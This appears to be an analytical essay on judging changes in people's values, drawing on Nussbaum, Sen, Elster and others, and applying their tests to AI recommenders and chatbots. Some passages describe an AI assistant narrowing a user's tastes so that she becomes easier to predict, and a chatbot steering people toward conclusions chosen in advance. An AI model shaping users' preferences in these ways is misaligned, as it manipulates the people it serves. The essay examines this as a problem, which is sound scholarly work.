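De Marco mainly discusses a realistic version of this problem, in which courts might order offenders to take drugs that increase empathy or undergo brain stimulation that reduces aggression. He concludes that, other things equal, the better such a treatment is at reforming people, the more likely it is to reduce their freedom. That may be a good reason not to impose it, but if it made a violent man gentle, we would hardly call his new values worse than his old ones. Conversely, someone can reason her way to cruelty while using all her capacities.

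So a value can fail a process test without the change being a loss overall. The test is more useful for deciding how strongly a person's commitment to a value suggests that it suits them. Suppose people who are free to choose, as Ann was, settle into a life of constant work 60% of the time if it suits them and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Ann's settling into it then triples the odds that it suits her. The brainwashers would have succeeded with Beth either way, so her devotion doesn't change the odds. The life may still suit her, but we would need other evidence to know.

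### Recommenders and chatbots

Ammann calls a change of values legitimate to the extent that the person determined it herself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Her examples are people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, which uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps supplying and becomes obsessed. Ammann regards Daniel's change as legitimate, Elsa's as illegitimate, and Finley's as having some features of both.

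She accepts that her criterion would sometimes prevent good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war, unless people could back out. But she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann applies the criterion to companies that predict behaviour they can also influence. Any such company can improve its predictions by learning more from past behaviour, but one with a great deal of influence can also make its users easier to predict. For example, an AI assistant might get better at ordering someone's dinner by narrowing her tastes until she always wants a burger and fries. Ammann considers such changes illegitimate because the person takes no active part in them and becomes less able to correct them.

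A reply to the essay points out that a system might do better with people whose wishes keep changing than with predictable users, as long as those wishes are always easy to satisfy. The reply also argues that even a company with the best intentions would struggle, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that before releasing a recommender, designers estimate how it would shift users' preferences and evaluate those shifts. One standard they suggest, the natural-shifts rule, compares users' preferences with what those users would have wanted without the system. This can catch changes too gradual for Mele's condition. But the rule becomes harder to apply as a system spreads, because even someone who never opens the app will have friends and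 newspapers that it has influenced.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, with the philosophical inquiry that Socrates practised. It presents such inquiry as the only general model so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. By this standard, the ChatGPT that argued Americans out of their economic mistakes was using rhetoric, even though it was told to be truthful, because the researchers had chosen the conclusion in advance and the chatbot would presumably have argued for it whatever the participants said. A chatbot that only asks questions could also steer people by its choice of questions. Researchers could look for this by checking whether users who start with different concerns all end up with the same values.

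The rule Sharma and colleagues used to recognise genuine moral learning in Claude conversations is closer to Christman's test, because it relies on the user's own reflection.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) relies less on people's histories. Its conditions include that people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and remain able to revise their aims. An auditor could check much of this without reconstructing how each user acquired her desires, so it is more practical than Mele's test or Christman's. But the freedom to leave protects only people who might want to use it, and Beth, though free to go home at five, has not wanted to since the brainwashing.

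## Women who accepted deprivation: judging by what people are able to do and be

Brainwashers changed Beth so that she no longer wanted to go home early. Many people, though, have never wanted to leave a bad situation because it is the only one they have known. Vasanti, an Indian woman, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She hated the beatings but thought wives had to put up with them, and it didn't occur to her that he was violating her rights.

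In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum compares her with Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, so hers had to support the children, and she did all the housework. Jayamma saw nothing wrong with any of this. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet had never thought of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy.

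Vasanti eventually left her husband, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. The women in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor after a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions. When Nussbaum asked what the biggest change had been, they told her, "We are cleaner now."

The women approve of the change, but they judge it partly by standards that the programme taught them. They are also much less satisfied than they were, so the programme might have looked like a failure in a survey of contentment. Critics of such programmes ask whether feminists are simply brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was proper. To answer these critics, Nussbaum needs a standard that depends neither on how content the women were before nor on how much they approve now.

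### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls it adaptive preference formation when people's wants shrink to fit what they think they can have. A utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from grapes he doesn't want, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them.

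Giving up wants can badly distort a measure of welfare based on the share of wants satisfied. A woman who wants ten things and has four of them has satisfied 40% of her wants. If she stops wanting the other six, the figure rises to 100%, though she still has only the same four things.

Elster accepts some adjustments of this kind. He finds the fox's preference suspect because it changed through a mechanism the fox neither chose nor noticed. He would have accepted character planning, in which the fox admitted that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit. He also accepts changes that come from learning, which he thinks are usually hard to reverse. Adaptive preferences, by contrast, reverse easily, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving to the country. As a practical check, he argues that if a person is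 free to do something and equally free not to, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it.

Elster's account is a process test, like those philosophers apply to Beth, and Nussbaum thinks it sorts the cases badly. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Both changes resemble the fox's, and both are probably for the best. But Jayamma had apparently never wanted equal pay, so she had no earlier desire to abandon. Sen's cases, such as the Indian widows who rarely called themselves ill, include this kind of lifelong habituation.

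Nussbaum distinguishes Jayamma from a disappointed singer by what each lacks, since people have a right to fair treatment at work but no right to be a star. She concludes that Elster needs a theory of which goods people are entitled to, and that no account of how preferences form can replace it.

### Correcting people's wants

Some utilitarians hoped to do without such a theory by counting only the wants people would have if they were thinking well. The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting a person's "true" preferences, those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for making a choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed counting as rational only the desires that would survive a long process of reflection on the facts, which he called cognitive psychotherapy.

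The women in Andhra Pradesh didn't know how poor their health was, so information was probably much of what they needed. It would have done less for Jayamma, who already knew the conditions at the kiln. Before she could object, she needed to believe that she was worth as much as the men. One could add a sense of equal worth to Harsanyi's "state of mind", but Nussbaum points out that this would introduce an unacknowledged moral judgement.

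Brandt's account has the same problem. He treats an aversion to marrying someone of another race as a mistake that comes from culture, because nobody would acquire it from experience alone. Nussbaum replies that a child without any moral teaching might also lack concern for the poor or a passion for justice. A method that removed everything people learn from their culture would remove those too.

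People may not always have a truer self to consult, either. In "Haimanti", a 1913 story by Rabindranath Tagore, a young husband loves and respects his wife and can see that his family's cruelty is destroying her health. He could take her away, but he gives in to his father, and she dies. At first he thinks of his love as the true part of himself and his obedience as mere habit, but then he admits that the habits are also who he is. Nussbaum takes the story to show that some people have no self independent of what they have adapted to. If she is right, asking what a changed population "really" wants may lead back to its new values.

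### What the capabilities approach counts

A capability is the opportunity to do or be something, and a functioning is actually doing or being it. A woman who fasts for her religion and a woman with no food may be equally underfed, but only the woman who fasts has the capability to be well nourished. Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them.

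Having a capability takes more than a legal right. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) explains Nussbaum's view with the example of reading. Almost every child is born with the potential to read, which is a basic capability. A child who has learned to read has an internal capability. She has the full, or "combined", capability only if she can also get books.

Nussbaum's list has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; and control over one's environment. Bodily integrity includes safety from violence at home, which Vasanti lacked. Practical reason means being able to form an idea of a good life and to think critically about how to plan one's own. Affiliation covers being able to live with and care about other people, and being treated as their equal.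 Control over one's environment includes taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Each entry has a threshold, a minimum that governments owe every citizen. More of one capability can't make up for a shortfall in another, so an excellent hospital doesn't compensate a woman who can't vote.

Sen has never endorsed a fixed list of capabilities, preferring that each society decide by public reasoning which ones matter for its purposes. In the LibreTexts textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen's remark that a hungry, sick person may still be happy if he has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". She also points out that a group with low aspirations may leave out capabilities it wrongly thinks are out of reach. Jayamma's village might have left out equal pay. Public reasoning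 is more democratic than a philosopher's list, but a change in values can affect it more easily.

### Calling a welcome change a loss

Suppose a country gradually stops sending girls to secondary school. After two generations everyone approves, including the women, who say they would have hated algebra and are glad to have married young.

Someone using the capabilities approach can still call this a loss. Fewer women can earn a living, follow a political argument or leave a violent husband, and many have fallen below the threshold. The judgment holds even though they don't want these opportunities. Nussbaum says she won't count a habitual preference for going without an item on the list, but will count an equally habitual preference for having it.

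Nussbaum doesn't decide the matter by counting people's preferences, so this doesn't rig the result. She agrees with Sen that being unable to get enough food matters in itself, whether or not the hungry person minds. Even if a government could make people perfectly content with very little, that would not settle what it owed them.

The approach also distinguishes good changes from bad ones when people approve of both. The circus clown blessed his father for breaking his legs, and people today approve of the abolition of slavery. Judged by the list, the father violated his son's bodily integrity, whereas abolition gave enslaved people some control over their bodies, work and families. Slaveholders lost wealth and status, but they had no entitlement to own people, so their losses don't offset the gains of those who were freed.

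### How much the list depends on approval

Nussbaum rejects the view, which she calls platonism, that desire has no bearing on what is good. Her main argument for her list of capabilities is that they belong to a life worthy of human dignity, but she gives informed desire a supporting role. If people from many cultures, free from intimidation, can agree on an entry, she counts that as evidence for it and as a sign that a society built around the list would be stable.

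Such discussions have changed the list. Nussbaum had paid little attention to property rights, partly because in American law schools she mostly heard about them from opponents of redistribution. Women in India convinced her that owning land in their own names mattered a great deal to them, so she gave property a more prominent place. Scandinavian colleagues insisted on adding a relationship with animals and nature. Some South Asian participants thought this was a romantic indulgence while people were suffering, and she admits that there is still no international consensus on the entry.

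Nussbaum gives particular weight to people's refusal to go back. Women who have learned to read don't wish they hadn't, and the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't return to their old way of living. Using Elster's contrast, she argues that these preferences look like the result of learning because they change in only one direction, and she doesn't think any of them could plausibly change back.

People's refusal to go back is weaker evidence than she suggests. Paul's vampires don't want to be human again, and most parents wouldn't undo having their children. People may refuse because they have learned something or because the change has remade them. To tell which, we would also need to know whether people who lose a capability go on missing it. If they adapt within a few years and would refuse to have it back, then people refuse to go back after losing a capability as well as after gaining one.

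Nussbaum considers women who return to a traditional life. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil, but she strongly opposed a campaign to force it on everyone. She had changed her mind about how to live, but she still believed women should have the choice. Her case illustrates why the distinction between capability and functioning matters.

Iran is a harder case for Nussbaum, because women there who had lived without restrictions apparently did campaign for them. She replies that these women are very unlikely to have foreseen how repressive the new regime would be. That may be true, but she could explain away almost any similar counterexample this way. She adds that the regime has been unstable because it thwarts central capabilities, though it had lasted about two decades when she wrote.

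The most serious objection, which she raises herself, is that any political system could defend itself by pointing to desires that it had produced. She replies that culture doesn't shape people completely. Nobody can argue a hungry person out of being hungry, and she thinks the desires for health, security, movement and the use of reason are also fairly permanent. This is convincing about hunger but less so about political participation, which many people seem able to do without.

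Nussbaum accepts that if the vast majority of people did not want these capabilities over a long period, the list would lose one important justification, though other arguments might remain. So a single generation that was content without them would weaken the case for the list less than a lasting, worldwide change in what people want.

### People who reject the list

Terlazzo objects that the list is perfectionist, meaning it rests on a view of what is good for human beings whatever they themselves think. In her later work, Nussbaum tried to avoid this by presenting the list as a set of political guarantees that people with very different religions and ideals could all accept. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum never adjusted her treatment of adaptive preferences to fit this change.

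Her argument depends on the idea of internal capability. Someone raised to think only of himself may have been born able to care about others and may live among plenty of people, yet he can't really care about them because he sees no value in it. If that is right, having some of the capabilities requires valuing them. A person who sincerely rejects one of these capabilities then seems to lack it, and the state can't treat her rejection as a free choice.

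Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. It should let them live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum's approach does because nobody has to use a capability. It should also treat them as authorities on their own good, and Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's approach fails to do this. If a woman has thought carefully about genital cutting and still wants it, a state that endorses Nussbaum's list of capabilities tells her that her conviction could never be part of a flourishing life, even if it lets her act on it.

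The rule is also unfair to people who grew up deprived. Terlazzo, who went to school as a matter of course, imagines coming to believe that women shouldn't be educated. If adaptive preferences have to come from deprivation, hers wouldn't be one. A woman who had never had the chance to go to school might hold the same belief and keep it after gaining every opportunity and thinking it over. On Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, this woman's preference would still count as adaptive unless she changed her mind.

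This objection is strong against calling someone's judgement defective, but weaker against counting the loss of a capability. A government can build a girls' school without telling parents who dislike it that they have misunderstood human life. But it can't be entirely neutral, because it has to decide that the school matters more than what the parents would have preferred.

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, distinguishes preferences that mislead about a person's interests from preferences that mislead about what she is owed. A kidnapped man who has grown fond of his captor is wrong about both. A poor widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be right about her interests, given her situation, but her acceptance of hunger does not justify giving her less food or medical care than a man who complains. So we can accept that a changed population knows what suits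 it now and still say that the change took away something it was owed.

Begon also replies to the charge that the list is circular because Nussbaum consults people with reliable preferences but seems to count preferences as reliable only if they favour the list. On Begon's version, a person must have had an opportunity before her rejection of it counts, but she doesn't have to value it.

Begon's solution has a weakness when values drift. She thinks the content of each capability depends on what people can reasonably expect in their own time, so the threshold for health was lower in the sixteenth century than it is now. That is sensible where medicine was primitive. But if a culture lowers people's expectations of friendship or political influence, the thresholds for those might fall too, unless someone could show that more was still feasible.

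### Is adaptation the problem?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. Most of us adjust our hopes to what is feasible, and someone who comes to love the career open to her isn't deceiving herself. Bruckner separates good adaptations from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. This test seems right for ordinary cases, and it doesn't imply that contented people have been fooled. But every self-endorsing change would pass it, as it would under Frankfurt's account.

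Dale Dorsey (2017) goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are bad, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. One could then say that the problem with Jayamma's situation is the unequal pay, which would be just as unfair if she had come to accept it by reading philosophy. This comes close to Nussbaum's criticism of Elster.

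In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari argues against Dorsey that some adaptations involve a distinctive mistake, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. For example, the fox in the fable, who once called grapes sour when they tasted acidic, might start calling them sour because they hang too high. He might not notice that his reason had changed, because he would still be using the same word.

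If that happens to a whole population, everyone may go on praising "friendship" or "freedom" while meaning something less demanding by the word. A survey of how much they valued friendship would then show no change. That is a reason to check what people can do as well as what they say they value, but it doesn't make adaptation itself the harm. Dorsey still seems right that we need some account of what is worth having before we can call the result a loss.

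### Disabled people who value their lives

Elizabeth Barnes has raised an objection about disability. She holds that a disability doesn't by itself make a life worse, although prejudice and physical barriers often do. *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025) contrasts her position with that of Peter Singer, who holds that disabled people's lives are typically worse.

Begon reports Barnes's objection that Nussbaum's approach treats physical disability as the absence of a basic good on her list, such as bodily health. A disabled person who is glad to be as she is would then prefer a life without one of those goods, and Nussbaum would have to dismiss her view as adaptive. Dismissing such views would silence people who are already used to being ignored, on the subject they know best.

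Barnes instead distrusts preferences that arise from social wrongs, such as those of an abused wife, but trusts preferences that arise from a person's own traits, including her sex, sexuality or disability.

Begon thinks this misreads the list. Being able to use one's senses needn't mean using all five. Barnes herself quotes a woman who describes her world without sight or sound as full of touch, power and beauty, and who plainly made rich use of her senses. Many deaf people lack education or suitable work because schools and employers cater for the hearing, and they object to that exclusion rather than to being deaf. Other conditions, such as chronic pain, take away central capabilities whatever society does. Begon would leave those people's preferences out when deciding what everyone is owed, without calling them irrational.

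This approach handles deafness better than pain. The deafness case also shows how much the judgment depends on how a capability is worded. If "use of the senses" is read narrowly, a deaf person's contentment counts as adaptation, but on a broader reading no capability is missing. Wording matters for cultural change too, since people who stop writing letters have lost something if the relevant capability is corresponding by hand, but not if it is keeping in touch.

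### Would the preference survive better conditions?

The philosopher Serene Khader offers a more careful test. In the definition that Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. We don't think she would have formed it under better conditions.

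Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the best kind of life. A nun who gives up comfort after years of having it doesn't meet the second condition. Jayamma's acceptance of unequal treatment probably meets all three, if her poverty was severe enough.

The third condition requires a guess about a life that nobody has lived, but evidence can sometimes support the guess. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, those who had grown up deprived made systematically different choices about whether to stay. This suggests that some would have chosen differently after a better childhood. David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for the idea that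 adaptation is widespread.

Khader also warns that outsiders may blame a woman's psychology when she has no alternative, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A development worker who suspects adaptation should therefore first discuss it with the people concerned and, if the suspicion holds up, look for a remedy with them.

Terlazzo regards this account as perfectionist too, because the first condition refers to flourishing. She would ask only whether people would be very unlikely to want the preference if they reflected carefully in better circumstances. In her version, a list of capabilities is a guide to what usually gets in the way of such reflection, and someone who in good conditions still rejects a capability on the list isn't mistaken.

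Terlazzo's version is more respectful, but it loses the feature that makes the list useful against self-endorsing change. If people reflect in excellent conditions and still prefer their new way of life, she has no grounds for calling their preference adaptive. With Khader's version we can at least ask whether the new life meets people's basic needs. Both tests also require someone to say which conditions are better, and that is easier in a village without clean water than in a rich country.

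### A contented population with curated culture

In a hypothetical country, everyone is well fed, healthy and safe. AI systems choose or generate most of what people read, watch and listen to, and provide much of their company. Over thirty years, people come to care less about politics and old friends, and more about comfort and private amusement. They are happy with this, and no government or company has forced it on them.

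The country does well under health and bodily integrity. At least three other entries could fail.

| Entry | How people could fall below the threshold | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reason | They can no longer make or revise a plan for their lives without a system's suggestions | Whether they can state and weigh alternatives on their own |
| Affiliation | They lose the ability to get on with people who disagree with them or need something from them | Whether they can settle a quarrel or care for a sick friend |
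| Control over one's environment | They can vote, but no vote affects the systems that shape their culture | Whether a majority that wanted a different system could get one |

None of these checks asks people whether they like their lives, though people might well do badly on all of them while being happy.

Unused abilities may also disappear. Nussbaum cites John Stuart Mill's view that mental powers, like muscles, develop only through use. The first generation to rely on AI companions would change how they live but could presumably still make friends if they wished, while their children might never learn how. Someone checking a list of capabilities could therefore find no loss until it had become hard to reverse.

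Curation can also improve people's capabilities. In India, the Self-Employed Women's Association made videos in which poor women worked as health workers or made films, and viewers gained the confidence to try such things. The videos changed what women wanted as well as what they knew. Nussbaum observes that other videos could teach women to stay indoors or to believe they were made for abuse, and she doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish the two kinds of video. We approve of the association's videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

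The hardest case is curation that gives people more opportunities but also changes what they want. A recommender may offer every book, film and language course in the world, and its users may know how to find them, yet gradually lose interest in all but a few kinds of entertainment. Their opportunities have grown, and under Nussbaum's approach, how they use them is up to them. She could object only if the system hid the alternatives so thoroughly that people didn't know they existed, because an option nobody knows about is hardly a real opportunity.

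The same is true of many changes in values that don't change people's opportunities. A devout population might become secular while keeping full freedom of worship. Its ancestors would probably have thought this the worst loss imaginable, but nobody would have lost a capability. The man who learned from his feed to prize national strength over tolerance may also have kept every capability he had, though his new politics could take some away from other people.

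Nussbaum intends this restraint because she wants people with different ideals to be able to accept the list. We could make the list more sensitive to curation by adopting Terlazzo's reading of internal capability, on which someone who sees no value in friendship isn't capable of it. Then a population that had stopped valuing friendship would have lost a capability even if nothing prevented its members from making friends. But we would be telling them that they were wrong about what makes a life good, which Nussbaum meant her political version of the list to avoid.

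## Self-reported and measured health in India: judging by objective indicators

In the early 1990s, life expectancy in Kerala, on India's south-western coast, was more than 70 years, the highest of any Indian state and well above the national average of 57. In surveys, Keralans also reported by far the most illness of any state, while people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, poor northern states with very high death rates, reported little. In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), the economist Amartya Sen adds the United States to the comparison. For most diseases, Americans reported more illness than Keralans, who reported more than other Indians, so the surveys alone would suggest that people in Bihar were healthier than Americans.

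Judging people's lives by a list of capabilities requires agreement on which opportunities make a life good. Judging them by death rates requires much less agreement, because parents in both Bihar and Boston want their children to live. If measured outcomes can reveal that people who report little illness are dying young, they might also reveal harm in a culture that approves of itself.

### Why healthier people report more illness

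Sen's explanation is that regular visits to a doctor make people healthier and also teach them which illnesses they have. Kerala had far more schools and clinics than most of India. *Examining the changing health care seeking behavior* reports a literacy rate of 94% in Kerala in the 2011 census, compared with 61.8% in Bihar, and one hospital bed for every 325 Keralans in 2004.

People might under-report illness for two reasons. Some don't know they are ill. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so someone who has never had it measured will honestly say she doesn't have it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's answers with their own diagnostic test results and found that people substantially under-reported both high blood pressure and lung disease. Others notice that they are breathless or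 that their back aches, but think this is normal at forty.

Only the second group resembles a population whose values have changed. A woman with undiagnosed hypertension has kept her standards and would probably be alarmed by her blood pressure reading. The woman with the bad back has learned to expect less, and being told about it would not surprise her.

Sen still thinks doctors should consider what people say about themselves, since pain and nausea are part of being ill and a doctor can't diagnose pain in someone who feels none. He compares self-reports to the observation that the moon looks small from the earth. Anyone standing in the same place would confirm it, so it is more than one person's impression, but it isn't evidence about the moon's size. Approval from people who have been through a change is similar, in that it accurately describes how the change looks from where they now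 stand.

He adds, however, that in a society that reserves skilled work for men, many people may believe women are bad at it, but living there doesn't force anyone to believe this, and some people don't. An investigator may therefore find critics of the belief who grew up in the same society as everyone else.

### Widows, widowers and the women who were missing

Sen's most striking example comes from a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. In the figures usually quoted, nearly half of the widowers called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". The survey was probably *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal 1949), which covered a rural area near Calcutta.

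This comparison is weaker than the one between Kerala and Bihar because it includes no measurement of the respondents' own health to check their answers against. The widowers may really have been sicker. Men could remarry more easily than women, so those who remained widowers may have been older or frailer. This seems very unlikely to explain a nearly twentyfold gap, but the example is persuasive largely because of what Sen knew about Indian women in general.

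Indian women died at higher rates than men at almost every age up to 35 or 40, but they typically reported no more illness than men and sometimes much less. They also used hospitals less, even in the big cities. When researchers asked rural women about inequality between the sexes, few described any, and some observers concluded that there was none.

Sen (1987) argues in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that this acceptance helps to sustain the inequality. A woman who thinks only of her family's welfare will ask for less food and medicine for herself. If so, her contentment is one cause of her poor health, and is therefore especially unsuitable as evidence that nothing is wrong.

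He also uses a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, the ratio of women to men. Africa had about 102 women for every 100 men, and India had 93. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women in the mid-1980s. Africa is a debatable standard, since ratios at birth differ between populations. But the figure includes people whom a survey of approval must leave out, because if a custom kills some of those who live under it, only the survivors can be asked whether they like it.

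### What later surveys found

People in Kerala have continued to report the most illness in later Indian surveys. The rates below, per 1,000 people, come from *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*.

| Year | Kerala | India |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 112 | 56 |
| 2004 | 266 | 95 |
| 2014 | 370 | 106 |
| 2018 | 294 | 79 |

Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar through decades of surveys with changing definitions of illness. Some of Kerala's excess is presumably real, because its people live longer and old people have more ailments to report. In an earlier analysis of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, the odds of reporting an ailment were about four times as high for people over 60 as for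 the comparison group. But the threefold rise in Kerala's reported illness between 1995 and 2014, shown in the table, doesn't mean that Keralans became three times as sick.

The main challenge to Sen comes from comparing individuals. If deprived people fail to notice illness, those with the least schooling should report the least of it. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, found the reverse in national surveys. People with no education had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the previous fifteen days as people who had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues got a similar result from the 2014 survey. But in the Kerala analysis, the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending one. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement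 of Health Disparities?* also cites surveys in developing countries where the rich reported worse health than the poor, although rich children were better nourished and less likely to die.

The two patterns can both hold at once. In the invented figures below, people in the same state share a standard for what counts as illness, and the poor are sicker than the rich in every state.

| | Really ill | Share of illness that people report | Reported ill |
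|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived state, richer people | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Long-lived state, poorer people | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Short-lived state, richer people | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Short-lived state, poorer people | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Within each state the poor report more illness, as Subramanian and colleagues would expect, so a researcher who compared neighbours would conclude that self-reports work. Across states, as Sen says, those with better measured health report more illness. Some direct evidence suggests that people in a region share a standard for judging their health. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) found that region generally affected how older women rated their health, even after accounting for objective signs of disability and illness.

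If values drift in the way that expectations about health seem to, comparing members of one culture with each other won't reveal the drift, because they may all have moved together. The comparison has to be with another place, an earlier date, or something that doesn't depend on the shared standard.

Self-reports are still worth collecting. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini, who found that in the great majority of studies, people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die. People may notice their health failing before any test can detect it.

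### A satisfaction score that stays at seven

Surveys of life satisfaction usually ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Suppose a country's average is 7, people gradually see much less of their friends, and thirty years later the average is still 7. One explanation is hedonic adaptation, in which feelings return to their old level. The other is rescaling, in which people feel worse but use the scale differently, perhaps because they now compare themselves with equally lonely neighbours. No survey can directly observe the first row of this table.

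| | Before | After, with adaptation | After, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good people feel, from 0 to 100 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| The feeling that people call "7" | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Average answer | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the explanation is adaptation, the country has lost no happiness, and anyone who thinks it has lost something must explain why friendship matters apart from how people feel. If the explanation is rescaling, the country has lost a good deal of happiness, and its people might agree if they could feel the difference.

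Teschl and Comim suggest a possible remedy, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "objective happiness", which draws on people's feelings at particular moments instead of asking them to judge their whole lives. This avoids errors of memory, but people must still rate each moment, and their ratings can drift.

A cleverer remedy is to use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. If people in Kerala say that a woman who gets breathless on one flight of stairs is in poor health, and people in Bihar say her health is fair, the two groups are evidently using the words differently, and researchers can correct for the difference. The work on reporting differences mentioned above did this in Indonesia, India and China. It found that social groups used the scale differently, but correcting for this didn't greatly change the measured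 gaps in health.

Vignettes rely on everyone picturing the same woman and judging her as they would judge themselves. A change in values creates a worse problem. Suppose a vignette describes a man who sees a friend once a month, and people rated his life a 4 thirty years ago but rate it a 6 now. They may be using the numbers more generously, or they may sincerely think that one visit a month is plenty. Vignettes work better for questions about climbing stairs than for questions about friendship, because the ratings can't separate a change in how people use the scale from a change in what they value.

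Another method is to ask people to score their past on today's scale. If the country in the table has rescaled by two points, people who remember the earlier years should now score them 9. If it has adapted, they should give the same 7 as before. But people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. With the proportions from the election panel, a true 9 would be reported as 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.8, and most of the evidence of rescaling would disappear. The method also can't be used after two generations, because nobody who remembers the earlier years is still alive.

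### Indicators for a contented culture

An investigator who can't trust satisfaction scores could look at what people do and what happens to them. The first thing to check is early deaths, because people who approve of a change and people who regret it both want to avoid them. Suicide is more specific to despair, but the recorded rate also depends on stigma, since families and coroners may report suicides more honestly once a culture stops treating them as shameful. Time diaries can show how long people spend with others, and monitors can record how long they sleep. Literacy and other skills can be tested with the same questions decade after decade, in case everyone's standard for "reading well" has fallen.

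Even death counts can mislead if they depend on asking people. After the Bengal famine of 1943, a survey asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and found more deaths among men than women. Sen points out that relief officials were reluctant to feed able-bodied men, so most respondents were probably women. A woman, he adds, usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, including her husband. Fuller records showed about the same balance of male and female deaths as in normal years.

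Experiments on phones and social media have begun to combine self-reports with objective measures. In *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 467 people. Some blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks but could still call, text and use a computer, while the others waited to do so later. Those who blocked it reported better mental health and more satisfaction with life. They also did better on a computerised test of attention, by roughly as much as people usually lose in ten years of ageing.

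The researchers report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but chance alone would produce 87.5% if the outcomes were independent and each was as likely to rise as to fall. The comparison between the groups is better evidence, but the participants were volunteers willing to give up mobile internet, many didn't keep the block on throughout, and they knew what the trial was about. Expectation could easily improve their reported mood, though it would be less likely to improve their scores on a dull attention task.

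The reports and the test agreed here, but they didn't in an earlier experiment. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is small, and their score on a news quiz fell by about 0.19. They also spent more time with family and friends. Life without Facebook was better on most of these measures, but someone who cares a great deal about an informed electorate could call it worse.

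The evidence on AI chatbots relies more on self-report. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning whether they typed or spoke to it and what they talked about. In all conditions, people who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less contact with other people at the end of the study. Participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it longer.

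The researchers could measure use from the logs, but they relied on a questionnaire for loneliness. A questionnaire is reasonable over four weeks but would be risky over thirty years. Loneliness is roughly the gap between the company people want and the company they have, so someone who comes to want less company becomes less lonely without seeing anyone more often. A study of long-term users of AI companions would therefore need diaries, or a check on whether users have anyone who would drive them to hospital.

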